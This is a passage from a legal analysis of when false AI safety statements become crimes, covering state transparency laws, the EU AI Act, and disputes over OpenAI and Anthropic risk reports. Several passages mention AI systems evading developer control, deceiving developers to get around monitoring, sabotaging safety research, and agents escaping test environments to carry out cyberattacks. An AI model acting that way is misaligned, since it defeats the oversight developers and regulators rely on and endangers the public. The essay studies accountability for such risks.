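By early December 2026 the Justice Department had neither brought charges nor announced that the investigation was over. In its first-quarter report, Tesla (2026) lists the department among many agencies that send it requests for information, and Autopilot and Full Self-Driving among the topics. Tesla does not say which agency is asking about which topic, so investors cannot tell from the report whether the criminal inquiry into self-driving claims is still active. Tesla added that, to its knowledge, no agency in a current investigation had concluded that any wrongdoing occurred.

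Tesla also faces civil pressure. In December 2025 California's motor vehicle department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla had used the names of both systems misleadingly. Shareholders are suing in Texas over what the company told investors about the systems. In June 2026 two senators asked NHTSA to review Tesla's own crash statistics for Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data*, 2026). Prosecutors might find those statistics more useful than the product's name, because it is easier to prove that a number is false than that a name is misleading. NHTSA is also examining why Tesla failed to report crashes promptly (Condon, *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis*, 2026). That inquiry resembles the early stages of the Cruise case, but late reporting is not a crime unless someone meant to obstruct the agency.

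### Why companies settle and individuals go to trial

None of these companies went to trial. Volkswagen fared worst. It pleaded guilty in 2017 to crimes connected with software used to cheat on emissions tests and paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine. Two of its employees went to prison in the United States, one for seven years.

A company has strong reasons to settle. It can be guilty because of what one employee did, it might lose government contracts if convicted, and its shareholders pay the fine. Boeing, a major supplier to the military, had particular reason to fear a conviction. A settlement also gets prosecutors money and promises of reform without the risk of losing at trial. An individual may face prison however much the company pays, and prosecutors must prove what that person knew and intended. They never brought a case against an individual over Toyota or Cruise, and they lost the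 one they brought over Boeing.

The cases of Forkner and Sullivan are therefore the best evidence of how juries treat individuals accused of hiding safety or security problems from a federal agency. Sullivan had the hackers sign a false statement and cut the facts from a summary, and both acts were hard to explain innocently. Prosecutors had no comparable document from Forkner, only an ambiguous message and a series of omissions. They had also charged him with wire fraud, so they had to convince the jury that a pilot arguing about training requirements was trying to obtain airlines' money. In Sullivan's case they only had to prove that he meant to obstruct the FTC and hide a crime. If an AI executive deceived a federal agency about a test, prosecutors would probably do better to bring charges like Sullivan's than to charge fraud.

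Companies may settle such cases less often in future. Prosecutors charged no individuals at Toyota or Cruise. The Justice Department's December 2025 policy ties charges against companies to charges against individuals, so under it prosecutors might have had to leave both companies to their civil regulators.

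## What the new AI transparency laws add

A developer that misleads the general public about a catastrophic risk often escapes the fraud laws because it is not seeking anyone's money. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws against this kind of falsehood. These laws are civil, and a state can recover at most $1 million for a first false statement. But they also require developers to make specific, dated claims and keep records, which could help prosecutors in a criminal case.

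### What developers must publish and report

California's governor signed the first of these laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on 29 September 2025. SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

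A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it takes, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. If the developer makes an important change to the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report summarising its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

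Other disclosures go only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks of using its models internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain any of these reports under the state's public records law.

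The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside this definition. The law also defines incidents narrowly. If a model broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or causing damage on that scale, the developer would generally have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring.

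New York's law follows the same pattern. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Large developers must also register with the office, which can fine them $1,000 for each day they leave false information in their registration uncorrected.

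Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on the same day, but developers need not publish frameworks under it until 2028. They must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make their claims easier for outsiders to check. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require annual independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company and cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

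### The ban on false statements

All three states use nearly identical words to ban false statements. No frontier developer may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it is following its framework.

The ban also applies to statements outside the documents that the laws require, and a state does not have to show that the developer wanted money. It can therefore cover a blog post, an interview or a confidential report about a model that the developer never sells. Wire fraud is hardest to prove in these cases. However, the laws do not define "materially". The usual test is whether a statement could influence a decision, and courts may struggle to apply it when the audience is the public and has no decision to make.

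The ban does not cover a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". Honest belief, however foolish, is a complete defence to fraud, but here the developer also needs a sensible basis for the belief. A company might sincerely write that its classifier screens every dangerous request even though nobody has checked it for a year. That would not be fraud, but a court could well find the claim unreasonable and impose a penalty.

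California's legislators added this exception while amending the bill and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York instead loosened its state-of-mind requirement. An earlier version of the RAISE Act barred only statements that developers "knowingly" made, according to National Law Review. The final version drops that word and uses California's exception, so the state no longer has to prove knowledge. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut both maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

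Only a state's attorney general can seek these penalties. The penalty sections also apply only to large developers, although the ban on lying about catastrophic risk covers small ones too. A start-up that trained a powerful model could therefore break the ban without owing any penalty under these sections.

For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. California's older unfair competition law may be a bigger financial threat. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count a violation for each person misled, so the total for a statement that reached a million people could be far higher than $1 million. SB 53 expressly leaves such laws in place.

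The three laws also impose a civil penalty on a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, whether or not it lied to anyone. Under *Countrywide*, by contrast, breaking a promise is not fraud if the developer meant to keep it when it made it. Several parties already accuse developers of violating SB 53 by not following their frameworks. A developer can still avoid the penalty by openly weakening its framework and publishing its reasons.

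None of the three laws creates a crime or requires executives to certify safety documents under penalty of perjury. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required that certification.

### Europe's larger fines

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines, but for a smaller range of falsehoods. It requires providers of general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs to this group.

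Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these providers under Article 101 of the Act for intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under a separate provision, companies that mislead national authorities or the bodies that certify AI products when answering their requests can be fined up to 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, normally whichever is higher.

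Both provisions are about misleading officials. The Act has no general ban on false safety claims to the public, so a false blog post would be a matter for EU consumer law. A careless error in an answer to the Commission can bring a larger penalty than a deliberate lie to the public would under SB 53. The Commission's fines are administrative, and Article 101 does not provide for imprisonment.

| Law | Who it covers | What they must disclose | Maximum penalty for falsehood | Civil or criminal |
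| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 (California), in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties and all penalties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use risk summaries, incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Civil |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | The same | The same, with incidents within 72 hours, plus registration | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil |
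| SB 315 (Illinois), from January 2027 | The same | The same as New York, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Civil |
| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Technical documentation, training-data summary; evaluations and serious incidents for the most powerful models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading the Commission | Administrative |

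### How civil records help a criminal case

A prosecutor in a fraud case needs a specific claim, and the new laws require developers to make many. A developer that once wrote only that it "takes safety seriously" must now report what it tested for, what it found and how much outsiders were involved. Developers publish each report with a particular model, so a court can compare the report with what the developer's files showed at the time.

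The required contents also make some omissions legally riskier. If a developer ran worrying tests and left the subject out of a voluntary system card, the omission was probably silence rather than a half-truth. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework. A reader who knows this will assume the summary is complete, so leaving out the worst assessment implies that it never took place. Prosecutors would still have to show that the omission misled people in a way that helped the developer get money.

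A defendant might argue that she published the report only because the law required it, not to sell anything. That would be a fair defence if nobody used the report in selling. It is much weaker if the developer used its system card as the report, as the law allows, and published it with the prices at launch.

The laws also produce evidence of what executives knew. Under SB 53, a large developer must give employees who work on critical safety risks a way to report dangers anonymously. It must share their reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. These records can link an employee's knowledge of a problem to the executive who made a statement about it. If a chief executive receives a report in March that the safeguards fail in Spanish, she will find it hard to claim in April that she thought they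 worked in every language. Her lawyers could still argue that she never read it, and the jury would then have to consider whether she had deliberately avoided reading it.

Pao and colleagues point to a similar rule in Connecticut's new AI law, under which officers and directors receive quarterly summaries of internal reports about catastrophic risk. They expect investors to use these summaries against companies whose public statements were more optimistic. The judge in the shareholders' case against GM and Cruise has already made this kind of comparison. Cruise had publicly suggested that its car stopped on impact, but the regulatory record showed that it had dragged the woman. At that early stage, the judge found the discrepancy enough to support the allegations that Cruise had made false statements with scienter. That was a civil case, and a criminal jury would need much stronger proof.

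An Illinois audit could have an even greater effect. Suppose the auditor reports that a developer released two models without a review that its framework requires. An executive who reads the report and then tells a customer "we have followed our framework in every release" knows that an outside expert has contradicted that claim in writing, though she may honestly think the auditor is wrong.

The laws also preserve evidence. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and must keep the original for five years. Five years is also the usual time limit for a wire fraud charge. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report certain concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, which may make it easier for prosecutors to find a witness who can explain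 the documents.

This can also help the defence. A developer that checked its figures, recorded the checks and sent the draft to the people who ran the tests has good evidence that its mistake was honest.

### When a false state filing is a crime

A false report to a state agency may be a crime under state law, even though the transparency laws do not say so. The law is clearest in New York. Under section 175.30 of its Penal Law, a person commits a misdemeanour by giving a public office a written document that she knows contains false information and believes the office will file. Prosecutors do not have to show that she wanted money or that the falsehood was material. If she also intends to defraud the state, section 175.35 makes the offence a felony punishable by up to four years in prison. In *People v. Kase* (1981), a case about a liquor licence, New York's courts held that a person can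 defraud the state by interfering with its power to enforce its laws, even without taking its money or property.

Suppose a model evades its developer's control for two days and causes an injury. To avoid an investigation, a manager reports to the New York office that the model was out of control for ten minutes. This is probably not wire fraud, because the office's regulatory decisions are not property under *Cleveland*. The false report would fit section 175.30 well, and very possibly the felony. A manager who believed the ten-minute figure would have committed neither offence, however careless he was.

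California has a similar law, Section 115 of its Penal Code, which makes it a felony to knowingly offer a "false or forged instrument" for filing in a public office. The word "instrument" traditionally suggests a deed or some other document with legal effect, but in *People v. Powers* (2004) a California appeals court held that the section could cover false fishing records submitted to the state's fish and game department. An incident report under SB 53 resembles those records because both are mandatory and regulators need them to do their jobs. No court has yet ruled on an AI report, and a developer would surely argue that a summary of a risk assessment differs from a fishing record.

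In Illinois, prosecutors could not easily use the perjury law, because the Act does not require developers to swear to their reports. The state could change this by requiring a sworn form.

Federal prosecutors also have to contend with the fact that section 1001 normally doesn't cover reports required by state law and sent to a state agency. Courts have made exceptions where the state agency is doing federal work. In *United States v. Wright* (1993), a man who ran a water treatment plant in Oklahoma had sent the state false measurements of the water's cloudiness. A federal appeals court upheld the use of section 1001 because the state was enforcing federal drinking water rules under the supervision of the Environmental Protection Agency. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, read the section more narrowly in *United States v. Facchini* (1989), a case about false claims for unemployment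 benefits in Oregon. It held that the lies were outside federal jurisdiction because the benefits were the state's, even though the federal government helped pay to run the programme.

SB 53 does not enforce any federal law, so *Facchini* would probably protect a developer that lied only to California. One way this could change is through incident reports, which the state may send to the federal government. If a federal agency was already looking into the incident and the developer expected the state to pass on its report, prosecutors could argue that the developer had knowingly made a false statement in a federal matter, though that would be a fairly ambitious use of the law.

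The other way is much simpler. SB 53 allows the state to designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, and a developer can then choose to comply with the federal rule instead. New York and Illinois have similar provisions. A developer that chose the federal rule might save some paperwork, but it would be reporting under federal law. A deliberate lie to the federal agency would fall squarely within section 1001, and staff responsible for it could face up to five years in prison.

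An engineer who falsifies an incident log to mislead the FTC can be guilty under Section 1519 even if the company reports only to California, because the statute does not depend on who receives the false report.

### The free speech objection

Developers may argue that these laws violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The leading test case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the summaries must cover details such as the data's sources, its approximate size and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information.

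xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued as the law took effect in January 2026 and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking enforcement while the case continued. As Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* describes, xAI argued that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation and that the law was too vague. It also argued that the law dictated what it must say, and so had to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

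Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) show that he treated the summaries as commercial speech and applied a less demanding test, which requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest and restrict no more than necessary. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use the information. He also criticised xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

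Although the judge refused to block California's law, he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). An injunction requires more than a possibility, but he plainly did not consider the argument frivolous. xAI appealed, and on 18 November it asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse him. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

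The appeal concerns training data, but in Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts say a broad ruling might invalidate other transparency laws, including future ones. The Knight Institute, which campaigns for free speech, supports California. It argued in a brief, described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), that courts should be lenient towards laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products.

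SB 53 may be more vulnerable than AB 2013 in one respect, because courts are warier of making companies publish judgements about their own products than facts. The chance that a model will help to kill 50 people is a matter of judgement, while the source of a developer's data is a matter of fact. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept in place a block on a Californian rule that made online businesses identify risks to children in their services, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025) recounts. The Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction for climate reporting in November 2026. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked the state from requiring reports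 on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

On that reasoning, the requirement to report incidents would be fairly safe from challenge, and the requirement to assess risks less so. California can reasonably reply that SB 53 lets each developer design its own assessments and requires only an honest summary. The state does not tell a developer to call its model dangerous. But the law does require developers to have a method for judging catastrophic risk, and a company that thinks the idea is nonsense could object to that.

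SB 53's ban on false statements could survive even if a court struck down the duty to publish, because the law provides that the rest remains in force if one part is struck down. The First Amendment does not protect fraud or misleading advertising, and a system card that helps sell a model is probably close enough to advertising for the same rule to apply. A chief executive's essay on whether AI will destroy humanity is closer to political debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California could therefore lose if it used SB 53 against such an essay, although the exception for reasonable good-faith statements would prevent most such cases.

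A developer would be unwise to lie in a report because it believes the law requiring the report is unconstitutional. In *Bryson v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court upheld a union official's conviction under section 1001 for falsely denying links to the Communist Party in an affidavit, without deciding whether the law that required the affidavit was constitutional. The Court wrote that there were legal ways to challenge the government's right to ask questions, but "lying is not one of them".

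## How current AI safety statements measure up against the criminal threshold

No prosecutor has yet brought a fraud charge over a safety statement about a general-purpose AI model, so an invented example shows the criminal line most clearly. A developer writes in a system card, "Our tests found no dangerous biological capability above our threshold." Under the developer's safety framework, a model is above the threshold if more than 30 per cent of beginners can use it to complete a specific harmless laboratory exercise that takes the same skills as making a weapon.

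The table gives six versions of the facts behind the sentence. In the first four, the developer publishes the card on its website when it launches the model, which it sells by subscription. In the last two, it also shows the sentence to investors while asking them for $2 billion. The table marks materiality as "met" wherever the audience would care if the claim were untrue.

| What happened | Falsity | Materiality | Property | State of mind | Likely result |
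| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 per cent of beginners succeeded | Absent | Met | Doubtful | Absent | No offence |
| A software fault hid half the successes, so the real figure was 36 per cent, and nobody noticed | Met | Met | Doubtful | Absent | No crime; possible civil liability |
| One exercise gave 24 per cent and another 33 per cent, and staff had good reasons to discount the second | Doubtful | Met | Doubtful | Absent | No crime; experts may disagree |
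| Staff tested a version two months older than the released model, and the card does not mention it | Met | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful | Usually civil at most |
| A second trial gave 41 per cent, and the chief executive read the result and left it out | Met | Met | Met | Met | Crime |
| Nobody ran any tests | Met | Met | Met | Met | Crime |

The software fault makes the sentence plainly false, but nobody lied. The developer loses that protection when someone finds the fault. If the sales team knows about it and keeps sending the card to customers, the case is close to the version with the hidden 41 per cent.

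The mixed results are harder to judge. Perhaps the staff discount the second exercise because 25 per cent of beginners completed it with only a search engine. A critic could answer that 33 is more than 30 regardless. The staff's position is much stronger if they recorded their objection before seeing the score. The developer could avoid the argument by publishing both figures.

Testing an older version produces a half-truth, because readers of a model's card assume that the developer tested that model. How much this matters depends on what changed in the two months. If the extra training only made the model more polite, few readers would care. If it taught the model a lot of biology, the old result is weak evidence about the new model, and an executive who knew this and used the card to win customers could be guilty of fraud. A developer can prevent the problem by saying which models a claim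 covers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February risk report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the more powerful Claude Mythos Preview.

The chief executive who left out the 41 per cent might say that she thought the second trial was a fluke and the model was safe. The jury might believe her, but she still told investors that the tests had found nothing above the threshold when she knew that one had. She could have described the result and explained why she distrusted it.

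So the criminal line normally falls between the older version and the hidden result, but a more dangerous lie is not necessarily a criminal one. The developer that ran no tests might face only a civil penalty under SB 53 if it never sold its model or raised money, while an executive who hid one bad trial from investors could go to prison.

### Four disputes about real statements

None of the disputes below is a criminal case, and no court has found that any of the statements was false.

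| Dispute | Kind of dispute | Stage | What a fraud prosecutor would lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Midas Project on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Civil, over how to read a safety framework | Allegation by a watchdog group | A clear falsehood |
| State suits over ChatGPT | Civil | Unproved claims in court | Proof of what particular people knew |
| FTC inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic | Civil | Collecting evidence | An alleged false statement |
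| METR on Anthropic's August risk report | Expert disagreement | Published criticism | A clear falsehood and a plan to get money by it |

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework. The framework requires special safeguards for such models to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, by releasing the model without these safeguards.

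Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied the violation, arguing that the safeguards are necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had explained its reading in the system card released with the model. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this.

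Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently, and said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a developer choose its own plan.

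The complaint has a serious weakness as a fraud case. Breaking a sincere promise is not fraud, and OpenAI's later statement that it was "confident" in its compliance is an opinion about a framework whose meaning is disputed. Customers could read the grounds for that opinion in the system card. A prosecutor would also have to rule out any reasonable reading of the framework that made the statement true. It would be easier to show that OpenAI sought money, since it sells the coding tool.

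The dispute would look very different if a pre-release message showed that staff agreed the safeguards were mandatory and that a manager then proposed the narrower reading to keep the launch date. There is no public evidence of such a message.

Ambiguity in its framework helps OpenAI less in a civil suit under SB 53, because a judge could decide what the framework meant and whether OpenAI had followed it. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

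### The states' suits over ChatGPT

In June 2026 a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, and the company promised to "engage constructively" with them (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*). Florida had already sued. On 14 October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports allegations that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

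The October suits rely on consumer protection laws, which generally let a state win by showing that a claim was likely to mislead its intended audience. Children are easier to mislead than adults. The state does not usually have to identify an employee who knew the claim was false.

A prosecutor would have to find an employee who made a safety claim knowing it was false, and harmful conversations alone would not prove that. A conversation in which ChatGPT encouraged a user's delusion is evidence of a dangerous failure, but the person who wrote that the product was safe may never have heard of it. Calling a product used by hundreds of millions of people "safe" also does not promise that it will never fail. Better evidence would be a claim about a particular protection, such as a filter for teenagers, together with an internal report that the filter often did not work and proof that the author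 of the claim had already read the report.

Another difficulty is that many people use ChatGPT without paying. A prosecutor's case would be simplest if it involved subscribers, especially parents who paid because of what the company told them about protections for children. For users of the free version, a prosecutor would have to argue that the company reassured them as part of a plan to sell them something later.

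Florida's suit comes closer to a criminal case because it includes a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation, which normally requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Even if Florida won on that claim, a criminal jury would have to consider the evidence for itself.

California's suit challenges a more specific claim, that OpenAI tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. If the claim was as definite as the state alleges, a jury could compare it with the records of the more than 80 incidents that OpenAI reported to the attorney general. A prosecutor would then have to establish which incidents happened before OpenAI made the claim, whether the people who approved the claim knew about those incidents, and whose money they were trying to get.

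### The FTC's questions

The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The subpoenas it sent Anthropic and OpenAI two weeks later are for gathering evidence and do not accuse either company of wrongdoing.

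Curi (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* that the agency wants documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, along with marketing materials. With these, an investigator can compare what the marketing staff wrote about a safeguard with what the security staff recorded. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify, and Axios reported later in October that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

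The FTC can bring a civil case over a deceptive claim without proving that anyone intended to deceive. It cannot bring criminal charges itself, but it can refer evidence to the Justice Department.

For now, the companies' answers to the inquiry probably create more criminal risk than their old marketing does. Prosecutors could charge an executive who hid an incident from the agency, as Joe Sullivan did at Uber, without proving that she was trying to get money. A lie under oath can also be perjury.

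The federal government has also begun to ask for incident reports directly. Curi writes that the administration's Super Intelligence Force, co-chaired by FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, announced in October that AI companies must immediately report incidents and fix their causes. It is unclear how the government would enforce this, but a deliberately false report could violate section 1001.

### METR and the factor of two

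According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products and internal systems, and that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. The pace matters because Anthropic's safety policy calls for closer attention to any model that crosses its early warning threshold for accelerating AI development.

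METR read a private version of the report that was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

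METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

A critic can fairly call the public sentence a half-truth, because it gave readers the company's best estimate but left out its doubt about whether the answer fell on the other side of the line. This omission is more serious than leaving out the lone junior lawyer's doubt in *Omnicare*, because the company had written the reservation into its own report.

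Still, the sentence matched the central estimate, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR's agreement about the overall risk also makes it harder to argue that the omission changed any decision about safety. Anthropic gave METR the private version, let it interview staff and allowed it to publish its criticism. Someone hiding a lie would be unlikely to do that, although the company kept the right to remove non-public information.

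It is also unclear whose money Anthropic could have obtained through the sentence. The company was preparing to sell shares when it published the report, so it had investors it could have deceived. But as Mowshowitz reads its securities filing, its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and investors who believe in that plan would presumably have been pleased to hear that research had doubled in speed. A company trying to raise its share price would have little reason to understate that figure. It might do so to avoid the precautions that follow from crossing a threshold, or to avoid alarming legislators, but under *Kelly* neither is a plan to obtain property. A prosecutor might answer that some investors would have worried about regulation, but would need evidence that someone at Anthropic had those investors in mind.

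Experts also disagree about the answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, warns that much of the evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain about how to combine it. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, while other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

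Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but its summary omitted that this applied only to well-specified tasks. An honest writer can easily leave out such a qualification, which is one reason the omission alone is weak evidence of fraud.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR reads the assessment and Anthropic's policy together as showing that the company has already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, but said it based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The October findings and the November announcement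 both came after the August report, so they cannot show that the report's statement about the July models was false.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the disagreement, but no one was misled about the fact that evidence was removed, because METR says where the redactions affected its conclusions.

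This case matches the invented developer with results of 24 and 33 per cent. The criticism is useful, and Anthropic would have informed the public better by printing its own caveat. To make it a fraud case, a prosecutor would need something like an August message showing that staff believed the figure was above two and that someone chose a lower one to help sell shares.

### What changes when a developer sells shares to the public

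Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC. The notice gave neither a price nor a number of shares because the company published it under a securities rule that allows only basic facts about a planned offering (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI filed a preliminary application at about the same time. Anthropic made its registration statement public in October and has since amended it several times. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that an early amendment added new text on AI safety along with the latest financial results.

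An offering makes it much easier to show that a company was seeking money, because the registration statement exists to sell shares. The company also files that statement with a federal agency, so a deliberate lie in it about a test result could violate section 1001 and the criminal provision of the Securities Act, as well as the fraud statutes.

Liability under section 11 depends on what the registration statement says on the day it takes effect, so a company can correct earlier drafts without becoming liable to investors under that section. Anthropic's registration statement had not yet taken effect when the company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, so it still had time to add what it had decided about the acceleration threshold. If Anthropic made a statement to prospective investors that it knew was false, that statement could still be evidence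 of a scheme, even if the company removed it from a later draft.

Anthropic's safety warnings are unusually direct for a company selling shares. Nolan quotes one that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The company also tells investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly perform its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or plant weaknesses in future models. It adds that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. An investor who read these warnings would struggle to claim that the company had hidden the general danger.

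A general warning protects a company less when the event it describes has already happened. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook over a warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data, because Facebook allegedly knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it without deciding the question.

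An AI developer could make the same mistake. Anthropic warns that misaligned behaviour could "result in models operating outside of our intended controls", and CBS News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments and carried out cyberattacks. Whether "could" misleads buyers depends on what else they know. Public disclosure of the incidents helps Anthropic, and a filing that describes them alongside the warning would be safer still. A company that used the same words while keeping an escape secret would be in serious legal trouble, because the warning would imply that no escape had happened.

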